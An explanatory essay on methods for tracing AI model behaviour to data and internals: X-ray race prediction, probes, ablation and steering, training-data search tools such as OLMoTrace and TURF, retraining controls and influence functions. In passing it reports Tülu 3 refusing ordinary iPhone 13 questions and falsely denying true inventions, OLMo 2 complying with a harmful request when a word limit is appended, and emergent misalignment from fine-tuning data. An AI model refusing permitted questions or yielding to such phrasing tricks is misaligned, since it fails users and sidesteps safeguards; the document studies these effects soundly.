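In the Tülu 3 experiments, the investigators tested a candidate pattern they already had. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found an effect but had no good candidate to explain it. They trained image models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical scans, a task radiologists generally believe is almost impossible. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of a group than to a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, the models reached 0.91 or higher.

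Gichoya and colleagues then examined physical and medical differences that might reveal a patient's race. For most, they tested how well the difference predicted race by itself, and whether image models could still predict race when that difference was unavailable to them.

| Candidate | AUC from the candidate alone | AUC from images |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 | 0.92–0.99 within groups of similar index |
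| Breast density | 0.54, or 0.61 with age | 0.81 on mammograms |
| Diagnosed diseases | 0.52–0.61 | 0.91–0.95 in patients with no findings |
| Age, sex, disease and build combined | 0.64–0.65 | above 0.95 |
| Bone density | not tested alone | about 0.95 with the brightest pixels clipped |

None of these candidates comes close to explaining the models' accuracy. The bone test is weaker than the others, because clipping bright pixels may leave some bone visible. Disease may also matter more than the other tests suggest, since a model trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75. But that drop may be due to a smaller training set, because balancing a dataset usually means discarding much of it.

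Next they looked for where the information was in the image. They divided X-rays into a grid of nine squares and found that removing any one square made little difference. They filtered out fine detail, and then coarse structure. Models trained on pictures without coarse structure predicted race well even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the pictures were X-rays. At a resolution of 4 × 4 pixels, models still predicted race better than chance. The filter experiments used new models trained on the altered pictures, so they show that the information is present in many forms, but not which form the original models used.

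Gichoya and colleagues also suggested that local differences in how hospitals take images did not explain their results, because their models worked across hospitals and also when trained on images from a single type of equipment. Later studies looked at this more closely.

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, removed all structure from 298,827 chest X-rays by counting how many pixels had each shade of grey. A model given only these counts could distinguish Black patients from others with an AUC of 0.77. The counts could still reflect body build or scanner settings, so Burns and colleagues took images from one scanner model and held the tube voltage and exposure fixed. A model given the full images had an AUC of 0.99 with or without these controls, so those settings can't be the main explanation.

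A model could also use view position as a clue to race if racial groups differ in how often they are X-rayed from each side. Hospital staff often X-ray bedridden patients from the front with a portable machine, and other patients from behind. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, report that earlier research found view position to be a major contributor to race prediction. *RadDiff* (2026), which used automatically written descriptions to compare X-rays of White and Asian patients, likewise attributes race prediction largely to non-biological factors.

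But a plausible explanation based on image acquisition can be wrong. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) describes using generated images to find which visible changes accompanied a change in a race classifier's output. Higher collarbones accompanied a lower predicted probability that the patient was Black. The expert panel suspected that view position was the cause, because collarbones appear higher in bedside images. If that were the cause, however, the panel would have expected higher collarbones to raise the probability.

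### Information that a model holds but does not use

These models had been trained to predict race, whereas a model trained to detect disease might carry the same information without using it. To check what information a model carries, researchers usually use a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model's output may not depend on it.

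A comparison model is useful here too. Ben Glocker and colleagues, whose work Sutariya and Petersen summarise, found about as much racial information in models trained to detect a single disease as in a baseline model trained on ordinary photographs, so training on X-ray diagnosis had added little of it.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured decoding and use separately for 24 patient characteristics, 10 X-ray findings and six general-purpose image models. They first trained a classifier to predict each finding from a model's activations, X. For a characteristic *a*, such as sex, they then estimated the part of the activations that a linear formula could predict from *a*, and subtracted it:

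X̃ = X − X̂(*a*).

Finally, they retrained the classifier on X̃ and used the fall in AUC to measure how much the prediction depended on *a*. They averaged this fall over models and findings, with bootstrap intervals from 10,000 resamples.

| Characteristic | AUC for decoding it | Fall in AUC after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | below 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.023) |

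Sex was the easiest characteristic to decode, but removing it made almost no difference. Heart failure was harder to decode, yet removing it mattered most. The strength of the association between a characteristic and a finding in the patient data predicted the falls much better, explaining about half of their variation. But for four of the ten findings, a formula fitted to the other nine predicted the size of the falls worse than a simple average would have.

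Because Kim and colleagues retrain the classifier after each removal, it can compensate by using other signals. A small fall in performance therefore shows that the classifier can do without the characteristic, but the original classifier may still have used it. The removal is also incomplete, since a small neural network could still decode sex and race from the altered activations, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.91. When they repeated the test for five characteristics with a method that also removes some non-linear information, sex and race again mattered least.

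Removing information about race does not necessarily narrow the gap in a model's accuracy between racial groups. In Kim and colleagues' data, the AUC gap between the best- and worst-served racial groups averaged 0.069, and removing race from the activations barely changed it. Sutariya and Petersen found something similar when they altered X-rays before training. On images from another hospital, blacking out everything except the lungs and their surroundings made race hardest to decode, but the difference in diagnostic accuracy between races was no smaller than with unaltered images.

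MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes research from 2024 in which the models that predicted demographics best also had the largest fairness gaps. This correlation could have causes other than reliance on demographic information, but it is a reason not to assume that decodable information is harmless.

### Removing and amplifying features inside a model

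Researchers can also intervene on a language model's activations while it is answering. They first look for a direction *v*, a particular combination of activations that corresponds to a feature such as formal wording. If *h* is the list of activations at some point in the model and *v* has length 1, they can remove the feature (ablation) or amplify it (steering):

- Ablation: h′ = h − (h·v)v
- Steering: h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength

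In the invented example, the developer could remove the formal-wording direction while the assistant reads the 100 formal requests. If the share answered with code fell from 30% to nearly 2%, that would be good evidence that the assistant uses the direction. The developer could also add the direction while the assistant reads the plain requests, to test whether it is enough to make the assistant answer with code. Any large disturbance can change a model's answers, so both tests need a control in which the developer removes or adds a random direction of the same size. The developer should also check that the assistant still answers sensibly in other respects.

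Amplifying a direction that researchers can read does not always have much effect. In May, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reported a preliminary result that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour. The readings can also be noisy. In the October *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved the Jacobian lens, a tool that lists the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The original lens averages over many positions in a text, some of which are noisy enough to corrupt the average. The new version discards most of those noisy positions and shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

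Two leading research groups have also lowered their ambitions for explaining models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems with more direct practical value, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. Investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on which contextual factors drove a model's decision, which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability tools. Anthropic already uses tools that translate internal activity into text to monitor models in production, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. As of December 2026, then, an ablation or steering result is useful supporting evidence, and it is much more convincing when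 an edit to the prompt has the same effect.

### Edits that change more than the pattern

It is hard to change only one thing when editing a prompt. A model may give shorter answers to a question translated from English into Malay simply because it is less proficient in Malay. A language model used to make a request less formal may also drop a technical term.

*RATE* (2024) offers a partial remedy, developed for reward models. The rewriter changes each text twice, first removing the feature and then putting it back. The investigator compares these two versions with each other rather than with the original. Both versions have been through the rewriter, so its accidental changes should largely cancel out.

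Suppose the invented assistant writes code for 30% of the original formal requests, 2% of their plain rewrites and 22% of those rewrites after the rewriter makes them formal again. The simple comparison gives an effect of 28 percentage points, and the corrected one gives 20. The other 8 points come from accidental changes the rewriter made. The correction assumes that these changes affect the formal and plain versions about equally, which investigators cannot observe directly.

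An edit can also produce an input unlike those the model normally receives. When Sutariya and Petersen blacked out the area around the lungs, they introduced sharp artificial edges that a model might use as a clue. Diagnostic AUC on images from another hospital fell from 0.742 to 0.696. Cropping the images to a rectangle around the lungs, which avoids these edges, gave an AUC of 0.738. Ordinary LaTeX documents don't contain the tag that Murray and colleagues used in their LaTeX experiment, so the size of the effect might differ on normally typeset questions.

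Even irrelevant text added to a prompt can change a model's behavior. Tülu 3 sometimes denies true statements about who invented something. When Murray and colleagues placed other conversations before such questions, every kind of conversation made the false denials less common, including examples of the model denying things. A researcher who compared a longer prompt with a shorter one could easily mistake this general effect for the effect of a particular pattern. Padding the shorter prompt with unrelated text until the lengths match would guard against that.

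### Patterns that stand in for each other

A model may also rely on several patterns, any one of which is enough to produce the behavior. For example, an assistant might write code whenever a prompt is formal or mentions a file. If a prompt has both features, the assistant stops writing code only when both are removed, so an investigator who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

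In the X-ray study, Gichoya and colleagues found that removing any one of the nine squares barely affected race prediction, but a single square was usually enough to predict race almost as well as the whole picture. Together, these results show that many parts of the image carry the same information, although the first result alone might suggest that no part matters much. Investigators should therefore test how well the model predicts with only the pattern as well as without it, and should remove likely substitutes together.

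If removing two patterns together has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, the model could probably use each one to make up for the loss of the other. The combined effect can also be smaller than the sum. When Kim and colleagues removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together, AUC fell by 0.026, about 44% less than the sum of the three separate falls. These characteristics overlap in the activations, so removing one also removes part of the others, and adding the separate effects counts the shared part more than once.

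### Heatmaps that look right for an untrained network

Making a heatmap doesn't require editing the input, but a convincing one can come from a network that has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed two checks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, and the other trains the network on images with shuffled labels. A heatmap that reflects what the original network learned should change noticeably in both cases.

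*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the tested methods fully passed. In one example, a network trained on handwritten digits with random labels could do no better than guess, yet many methods still produced a sensible-looking heatmap for a zero. Such a map probably shows the outline of the digit, which is in the picture whatever the network has learned. Some numerical comparisons also detected a difference between trained and randomised networks where the maps looked very similar, so looking at the maps was not always a good way to judge them.

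A method that fails these checks may still be useful. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends partly on the task. On specially designed tasks, guided and ordinary backpropagation did equally well on modified checks. The paper also cites evidence that modern networks can be surprisingly capable even with random weights, so a random network is a less neutral comparison than it seems.

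Editing an image can settle whether a highlighted region matters in a particular case. When Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted a source tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier called it a horse. Gichoya and colleagues covered the regions that heatmaps had highlighted in their X-rays. Race prediction got worse, so those regions mattered, but the AUC was still at least 0.67.

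## Searching the training data and checking a source by retraining

Editing prompts can show that a model relies on a pattern, but not which training examples the model learned it from. To find those examples, an investigator has to search the training data, and for most models only the developer can do that.

### Who can search the data

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual assessment of companies that develop large AI models, lists training data among the subjects those companies disclose least about. An outsider can measure how often Claude Haiku 4.5 rejects true sums and which wordings trigger this error, but can't search the training data for the examples that cause it.

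Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but not its training data. Fully open models come with both. Ai2's public *tulu 3 datasets* page has the 939,000 example answers that Tülu 3 learned from, along with its preference pairs. Ai2 built Tülu 3 on Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data are not public. *Olmo 3* includes the pretraining data too, along with the code and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The Marin and Apertus model families also have published training data.

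Comparing checkpoints from different stages of training can narrow the search before anyone reads the data. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, compared OLMo 2 7B before and after preference training. Both versions refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)", the earlier version still refused, but the later one complied in 95% of samples. It therefore makes sense to start looking for the source in the preference pairs rather than in the example answers used earlier in training.

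Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can hide changes that cancel out. Sun, Conmy and Engels found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that safety-related values in Olmo 3 7B increased during training on example answers and decreased during preference training.

Open data can also reveal behaviour that nobody would think to test. Ai2 (2026) describes how Goodfire used the preference data for Olmo 3 to predict how training on it would change the model. One prediction was that the model would become more willing to write fan fiction about characters who relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. Preference training did have this effect.

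### Keywords and exact matches

The simplest way to search training data is to look for a word. Tülu 3 refuses ordinary questions about the iPhone 13. Murray and colleagues searched the example answers it was trained on for the phone's name and found several that refuse to give technical details about it. The phone came out in 2021, about two years before the underlying model's pretraining text ends, so the model is unlikely to be refusing because it knows nothing about the phone. The researchers think it learned to refuse questions that mention the phone's name when it should have learned to refuse requests for confidential information.

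Keyword search works well here because the name is rare and occurs in both the failing prompts and the training examples. It wouldn't help much with "Is 5+8=13?", which contains nothing distinctive, or with a quality such as formality, which many different words can convey.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for exact wording. It compares a model's answer with all of the model's training data, which for OLMo 2 32B is 4.6 trillion tokens. Reading that much text for every answer would take too long, so it uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow it. Passages that begin the same way are next to each other in this list, as in a dictionary, so one lookup can find the longest run of words, starting from a given point in the answer, that also occurs in the data.

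The tool does this for every starting point at once and discards runs that lie inside longer ones. It then multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each remaining run and keeps the runs with the lowest products, which it treats as the most unusual. The number kept is one for every 20 tokens in the answer, or about 23 for an average answer of 458 tokens. The tool retrieves up to ten documents for each of these runs and ranks them by how many words they share with the whole conversation. The whole process takes about 4.5 seconds.

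In one example, OLMo correctly solved a competition problem, and the tool found one line of its calculation word for word in the post-training data. That line works out that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. The model may have memorised it, but a model that had learned to do such calculations would probably write the same thing. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the answer.

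Exact matching also misses sources that have been reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source first much less often than a competing method. Each renamed variable breaks the match, leaving short fragments that many documents share.

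Deleting exact matches can leave the source in place. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word from the first half. They deleted every exact copy from the pretraining data and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete about 40% of the passages. Some passages survived in the data as near-duplicates or shorter fragments, and others were easy to predict, such as counting sequences. When a stricter filter also deleted partial matches, the share completed was about 1%.

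### Similarity search

A similarity search ranks all training examples by how close they are to a query, so it doesn't need an exact match. BM25, a formula long used in search engines, scores documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Other methods compare embeddings or a model's activations.

Word matching, the older method, can be hard to beat for finding the training documents that support a fact, because a question about a fact usually contains the same names as those documents. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports that with Llama 3.1 8B, the word-matching method BM25 had a recall of 87% in its top 50 results, compared with 37% for a method that compares activations. Word matching is less suited to investigating a habit such as contradicting users, because there are no such names to search for.

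A document can also influence an answer without resembling it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) found that BM25 was better at finding documents that state a fact than gradient methods, which estimate influence from the training process. But those documents were not always the ones that affected the model's prediction.

To trace an odd habit, an investigator also needs to separate the form of a prompt from its subject. Murray and colleagues found this difficult with embeddings of whole prompts. For example, the embedding of a formally worded request for a recipe might be near those of other recipe requests and far from those of other formal requests.

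### How TURF matches a failure to training data

TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features) starts from a single bad answer, such as one found by SURF. It looks for training answers that do the same thing, then checks what the prompts for those answers have in common.

1. A language model writes ten short attributes for every training prompt and ten for every training answer. A prompt attribute might be "uses formal vocabulary", and an answer attribute "provides code examples".
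2. TURF converts the attributes to embeddings and sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters. "Informal tone" and "casual register" fall into the same cluster and so count as one feature. The first two steps are needed only once per dataset.
3. A language model lists ten attributes of the bad answer without seeing the rubric. A second model, which does see it, picks the three attributes most responsible for the failure. When a single model did both jobs, it tended to restate the rubric, with attributes such as "didn't follow instructions".
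4. For each chosen attribute, TURF retrieves the 1,000 nearest attributes of training answers.
5. It looks up the prompts that belong to those answers and counts how many have an attribute in each cluster.
6. It assigns the attributes of the failing prompt to clusters as well. The attribute whose cluster has the highest count is the proposed trigger.

Murray and colleagues give the example of a user who asked for an explanation of the sorting method mergesort in at most ten words and without code, but got a long answer with code. "Mentions a programming concept" had 847 hits out of 1,000, "mentions Python" had 312, and "is in Korean" had 3.

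They also used TURF on two failures described earlier. In one, Tülu 3 wrote unrequested code in reply to a formally worded prompt, and the chosen attribute of the answer was its extensive code examples. Of the 1,000 nearest matches, 831 had prompts with highly formal and elaborate vocabulary. This fits the earlier finding that one coding dataset, CodeAlpaca, contains most uses of "elucidate".

When Tülu 3 credited another company's model to Ai2, the leading feature was that the prompt asked who had created an AI model. It had 212 hits out of 1,000, fewer than the earlier 831, but only 220 prompts in the whole dataset concern the model's identity, so the search had apparently found nearly all of them.

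### What to compare a hit count with

A count of 831 means little without knowing how common formal prompts are in the data as a whole. If *h* of the 1,000 matches have a feature, and *n* of the *N* training prompts have it, the useful figure is the lift:

lift = (*h* / 1,000) ÷ (*n* / *N*).

Identity prompts make up 220 of 939,000, or 0.023%. A random draw of 1,000 examples would contain 0.23 of them on average, so 212 hits is a lift of about 900. Murray and colleagues don't report the overall share for formal vocabulary. If 5% of all prompts were in that cluster, 831 hits would be a lift of about 17, but if 60% were, the lift would be only 1.4. The concentration of "elucidate" in one coding dataset suggests that the lift is well above 1. Still, the 212 identity hits are better documented than the 831 formal-vocabulary hits because their overall share is known.

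TURF picks the feature with the highest raw count, which favours common features. For example, "is written in English" would probably score highly for almost any failure. In the mergesort case, a high count for programming concepts is expected because most answers with code are replies to programming questions.

Lift also answers a more useful question than the raw count does. The count shows how often answers with code had formal prompts, but an investigator wants to know how much more often formal prompts got code. The two ratios are equal:

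P(formal | code) / P(formal) = P(code | formal) / P(code).

In the invented dataset from the first section, 68% of the answers with code (170 of 250) had formal prompts, compared with 20% of all answers. Code appeared in 85% of the answers to formal prompts, compared with 25% of all answers. Both ratios are 3.4. With real search results, the two ratios are only approximately equal, because the nearest 1,000 matches may not be typical of all answers with the behaviour.

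Even a large lift may be due to a different feature. If most of the matching answers come from CodeAlpaca, anything else that distinguishes CodeAlpaca's prompts will have a high count too. Researchers can check for this by repeating the count on answers in other datasets that contain code. If formal prompts are still over-represented, the link between formality and code isn't only a result of CodeAlpaca's prompts being formal.

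### Retraining on different amounts of the suspected data

A search can return examples that match the behaviour perfectly even though the model would behave the same way without them. The model may have learned the behaviour in pretraining, or from other examples that the search missed. The most direct way to check whether the examples caused the behaviour is to train again with them removed, added or altered.

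Murray and colleagues used retraining to check the source of "I hope it is correct", a phrase that Tülu 3 tends to add to its solutions to two-part mathematics problems. They trained a grid of models, varying the number of problems with the phrase and the number of problems from the same source with the phrase deleted. Models that never saw the phrase in their example answers never used it, so pretraining alone was not enough to produce it. How often the other models used the phrase depended on the mix of the two kinds of problem.

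Their main experiment examined a more harmful habit, Tülu 3's denial of true statements about inventors. The training data include CoCoNot, a set of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users and reject false premises. About 250 of these prompts are about inventions. One asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answer is that he didn't. The trained model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, although he did. The answers to the invention prompts are all denials, so a model can get every one right by denying whatever a question of this form assumes.

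In the first set of runs, Murray and colleagues varied the number of examples that deny a false invention and the number of added examples that answer a question about a true one. They then measured how often each model denied true inventions. Removing denials lowered the rate, and so did adding correct answers about true inventions. All the models still rejected more than 90% of false claims, so both remedies preserved the behaviour that the data were meant to teach.

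Varying the amounts gives much better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison. Removing any data changes a training run slightly, but an accidental effect is unlikely to grow and shrink with the number of denials. Adding examples works even with all the denials left in place. This separately suggests that the problem is the lack of true inventions to contrast with the false ones.

In the second set of runs, Murray and colleagues again varied the number of invention denials, with and without the rest of CoCoNot. Models trained without the rest of CoCoNot generally denied true inventions less often, so that data also contributes to the habit, although it doesn't contain these invention questions.

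By contrast, Murray and colleagues report no retraining to check why the model writes unrequested code or credits other companies' models to Ai2. The evidence that the 220 identity prompts caused the false credits is still fairly strong, because few other texts would suggest that Ai2 made Claude. The evidence that CodeAlpaca caused the unrequested code is weaker, because the model could have learned the association in pretraining.

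### Why one dataset may not deserve all the blame

Murray and colleagues take the second set of runs as a sign that datasets interact. A lower overall rate doesn't quite establish this, because two datasets could each add a fixed amount to the rate. They interact only if the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. The difference matters for anyone who wants to say how much of a behaviour comes from each dataset. Suppose that four training runs gave these invented rates of denying true inventions:

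| | Rest of CoCoNot absent | Rest of CoCoNot present |
|---|---|---|
| Invention denials absent | 5% | 15% |
| Invention denials present | 25% | 60% |

Removing the invention denials from the full dataset lowers the rate by 45 percentage points, and removing the rest of CoCoNot instead lowers it by 35. Those figures sum to 80, but removing both sets lowers the rate by only 55 points. The 25-point difference is the interaction, an effect that requires both sets and is therefore included in both separate figures. The denials add 45 points when the rest of CoCoNot is present and 20 when it is absent, so neither number alone can be treated as the denials' share.

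From such results, a developer could conclude that removing the 250 denials from this mix would lower the rate by 45 points, but should not expect the same drop in a different mix. When two datasets teach related behaviour, investigators should test all four combinations (both datasets, each one alone, and neither) if they have the resources.

### Controls for a removal test

A removal test needs a control in which the investigator removes the same number of examples at random. Less data usually means fewer training steps, which can weaken a behaviour no matter which examples were removed.

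In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. They then used several methods to each choose 6,000 examples to remove, and retrained on what each method left.

| Method of choosing what to remove | Financial examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
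|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Gradient method | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |
| Known labels | 6,000 | 0.0% |

Compared with no removal, the gradient method lowered the rate by 6.6 percentage points and random removal lowered it by 4.8, so choosing the examples with the gradient method gained very little.

This experiment was a positive control, a check that the methods can find a source when one exists. Rosser and Lee then applied the same methods to a model fine-tuned on about 25,000 examples from Olmo 3's post-training data. They looked at seven behaviours, including bold formatting, giving both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. For most of these, removing the 10% of examples that a method ranked highest did no better than removing examples at random. Because the methods had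 worked in the positive control, this suggests that most of these behaviours have no small, separate source in the fine-tuning data. A model trained only on coding problems also showed most of the behaviours.

Refusal was the main exception, since removing the highest-ranked examples made refusals less common. When Rosser and Lee added such examples to the coding-only data, refusals returned. Together, these results are good evidence that these examples are a source of the behaviour.

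Researchers also need to check that the retrained model still works. In one case, removing training data seemed to stop the model from citing ethical frameworks, but the retrained model also matched the model from before fine-tuning on every other behaviour measured, so it had apparently failed to become an assistant at all.

Changing examples instead of removing them keeps the amount of data the same. Goodfire tried both on the 378,000 preference pairs that led OLMo 2 to comply with harmful requests. Removing the 30,000 pairs most closely associated with the behaviour reduced it by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs reduced it by 78%, but slightly worsened performance in mathematics. Many of these pairs had a harmful answer marked as preferred and a refusal marked as rejected, so the labels probably contributed to the behaviour.

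Goodfire got an even larger reduction, 84%, by dropping every pair that contained an answer from any of four of the 20 language models that wrote the data. The four models aren't necessarily a better explanation, though. If all 20 had contributed equally, dropping four would discard more than a third of the pairs, compared with 8% for dropping the 30,000 pairs. Each ranking method Goodfire tried also picked a different four.

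### Repeated runs and cheaper stand-ins

D'Amour and colleagues found that the random seed alone can change a model's behaviour, so investigators need several training runs of each version. Each control run should remove a new random selection of data. Suppose that runs on identical data vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference between versions then extends about 11 points either way with three runs of each version, and about 5 with ten. Sampling more answers from the same few models doesn't reduce the variation between runs.

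Retraining is often the main expense. Goodfire could score all 378,000 pairs for about $30 once its method was set up, or for $320 to $500 with the alternatives. Rosser and Lee spent most of their time and money on retraining, even though they used only 1% of the fine-tuning data and trained only a small set of added weights. Starting from the last checkpoint before the behaviour appears avoids repeating earlier stages of training.

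A single pretraining run can be unaffordable, so Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, shared the cost of one run among ten experiments. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens and changed 1.8% of them, making separate changes for each experiment. They reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies this way. The method works only if the experiments don't affect each other, which Bordt and Pawelczyk tested beforehand by continuing to train existing checkpoints. It would be a poor way to separate the effect of the invention denials from that of the rest of CoCoNot, because both affect the same behaviour.

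Bordt and Pawelczyk also found signs that data used late in training affect the finished model more than earlier data. Investigators who add or replace examples should therefore put them at the same points in every training run.

Using a smaller model is the other common way to save money, but the results may depend on how it was trained. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that even minor changes to the learning rate, which sets how far each step adjusts the model, can reverse which of two datasets looks better. It compared datasets by the model's overall prediction error, and a specific habit may be more or less sensitive to the learning rate. Repeating the main comparison at two or three learning rates would be a sensible precaution.

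A stand-in should also resemble the real model in the relevant respects. Rosser and Lee's stand-in gave usable answers as an assistant about 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published Olmo 3 model, so their failure to remove most behaviours might not carry over to the full model. The smallest version of Tülu 3 is a better-supported stand-in because it shares several habits with the larger versions, although tests on it may overstate how strong those habits are in the larger versions.

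### Allowing for later training

Murray and colleagues' retraining tests covered only the stage in which Tülu 3 learns from example answers. Later stages can strengthen or weaken a habit, so if removing a dataset halves the habit after the tested stage, it won't necessarily halve it in the released model.

The full test is to run every later training stage on two versions of the model, one trained with the suspected data and one without. If that takes too much compute, an investigator can compare the existing checkpoints to see whether the habit survives, as Tülu 3's use of sympy did. This comparison can show that the released model still has the habit, but not how much of it would remain if the developer removed its source.

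## Estimating the influence of individual training examples

Retraining can test a suspected group of examples, but repeating it without each of Tülu 3's 939,000 example answers in turn would take too much compute. Training data attribution methods estimate the results without retraining. They give each example an influence score, the estimated change in some behaviour if that example had slightly more or less weight in training. An investigator can then rank a whole dataset, read the highest-scoring examples and retrain only to check those.

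### The influence function

Most of these methods start from the influence function, which statisticians developed for much simpler models than today's. Write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and ℓ_i(θ) for the loss on example *i*, which measures how badly the model fits that example. Training looks for the θ that minimises the weighted total

Σ_i w_i ℓ_i(θ).

Normally every example has a weight w_i of 1. Removing an example means setting its weight to 0.

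At the minimum, no small change in the parameters lowers the total, so the slopes of the separate losses cancel out:

Σ_i w_i ∇ℓ_i(θ) = 0.

Here ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of the loss on example *i*, a list with one slope for each parameter. Now give one example, *m*, slightly more weight. Its gradient unbalances the sum, and the parameters have to shift until the sum is zero again. The size of the shift depends on the Hessian, H, a table of how quickly each slope of the total changes as each parameter changes. Differentiating the equation with respect to w_m gives

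∇ℓ_m + H · dθ/dw_m = 0, and therefore dθ/dw_m = −H⁻¹∇ℓ_m,

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H.

An investigator usually cares about a behaviour rather than the parameters themselves. Let φ(θ) be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability that the model answers a recipe request with code. Its gradient, ∇φ, describes how φ responds to small changes in the parameters. The influence of example *m* on the behaviour is then

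dφ/dw_m = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_m,

where ᵀ means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. From right to left, ∇ℓ_m is the pull that the example exerts on the parameters. H⁻¹ turns this pull into a movement, which is large in directions where the total loss is nearly flat and small where it is steep. ∇φ turns the movement into a change in behaviour. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters downhill, against the slope.

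A positive score means that extra weight on the example would increase φ. Removing the example lowers its weight by 1, so the predicted effect of removal is the score with its sign reversed. Some papers leave out the minus sign because they define the score as a reduction in loss, so readers need to check which sign convention a published ranking uses.

### A fit to four numbers

Suppose the model is a single number θ, fitted to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 by squared error. The loss on a data point *z* is ½(θ − *z*)², and the best fit is the mean, 4. The gradient for the point 10 is θ − 10 = −6. Each point adds 1 to the curvature, so H is 4. If the behaviour of interest is the fit itself, ∇φ is 1, and the influence of the point 10 is −(1/4)(−6) = 1.5. The formula predicts that removing the point will lower the fit by 1.5, to 2.5. The fit actually falls by 2, to 2, which is the mean of 1, 2 and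 3.

| Point removed | Predicted change in the fit | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.75 | +1.00 |
| 2 | +0.50 | +0.67 |
| 3 | +0.25 | +0.33 |
| 10 | −1.50 | −2.00 |

The prediction is too small because the formula assumes that the slope at the point's full weight stays the same as the weight falls to zero. If the point 10 has weight *w*, the best fit is (6 + 10*w*)/(3 + *w*), and its slope is 24/(3 + *w*)², which rises from 1.5 at *w* = 1 to 2.67 at *w* = 0. The slope rises because the point 10 also adds to the curvature, which limits how far the fit moves. Without the point, the curvature is 3 rather than 4, and 6/3 gives the correct change of 2.

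All four predictions are three-quarters of the true change, so the ranking is right even though the sizes are wrong. With 1,000 data points, the shortfall for removing one of them would be 0.1%. The effect of removing a group is harder to predict. Adding the scores for 3 and 10 gives a predicted change of −1.25, but removing both leaves 1 and 2, whose mean is 1.5, so the true change is −2.5. In this example, the percentage error depends only on the share of the data removed. In a neural network, it can also depend on how the examples interact, as the invention denials and the rest of CoCoNot may do in Tülu 3.

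### Approximations for large models

For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. The formula also assumes that training reached a minimum, but developers of large models usually stop earlier.

EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, makes H manageable. It ignores the entries that link different layers of the network and approximates each layer's remaining entries by combining two much smaller tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full table would have about 280 trillion entries, while the two smaller ones have about 34 million in total.

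TracIn does not use H. One step of ordinary gradient descent on example *m* moves the parameters by −η∇ℓ_m, where η is the learning rate, which changes the behaviour by about −η∇φᵀ∇ℓ_m. TracIn sums such products over several checkpoints. A version that needs less compute uses only the final checkpoint and divides each product by the lengths of the two gradients, which gives their cosine similarity. This prevents examples with unusually large gradients from dominating the ranking.

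TRAK shortens each gradient from millions or billions of entries to perhaps a few thousand by multiplying it by a table of random numbers, a technique called random projection. Similar gradients tend to remain similar, and the curvature table for the shortened gradients is small enough to invert.

Datamodels estimate influence without gradients. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and measure φ for each one. They then fit a linear regression that predicts φ from which examples were in the subset, and each example's coefficient is its score.

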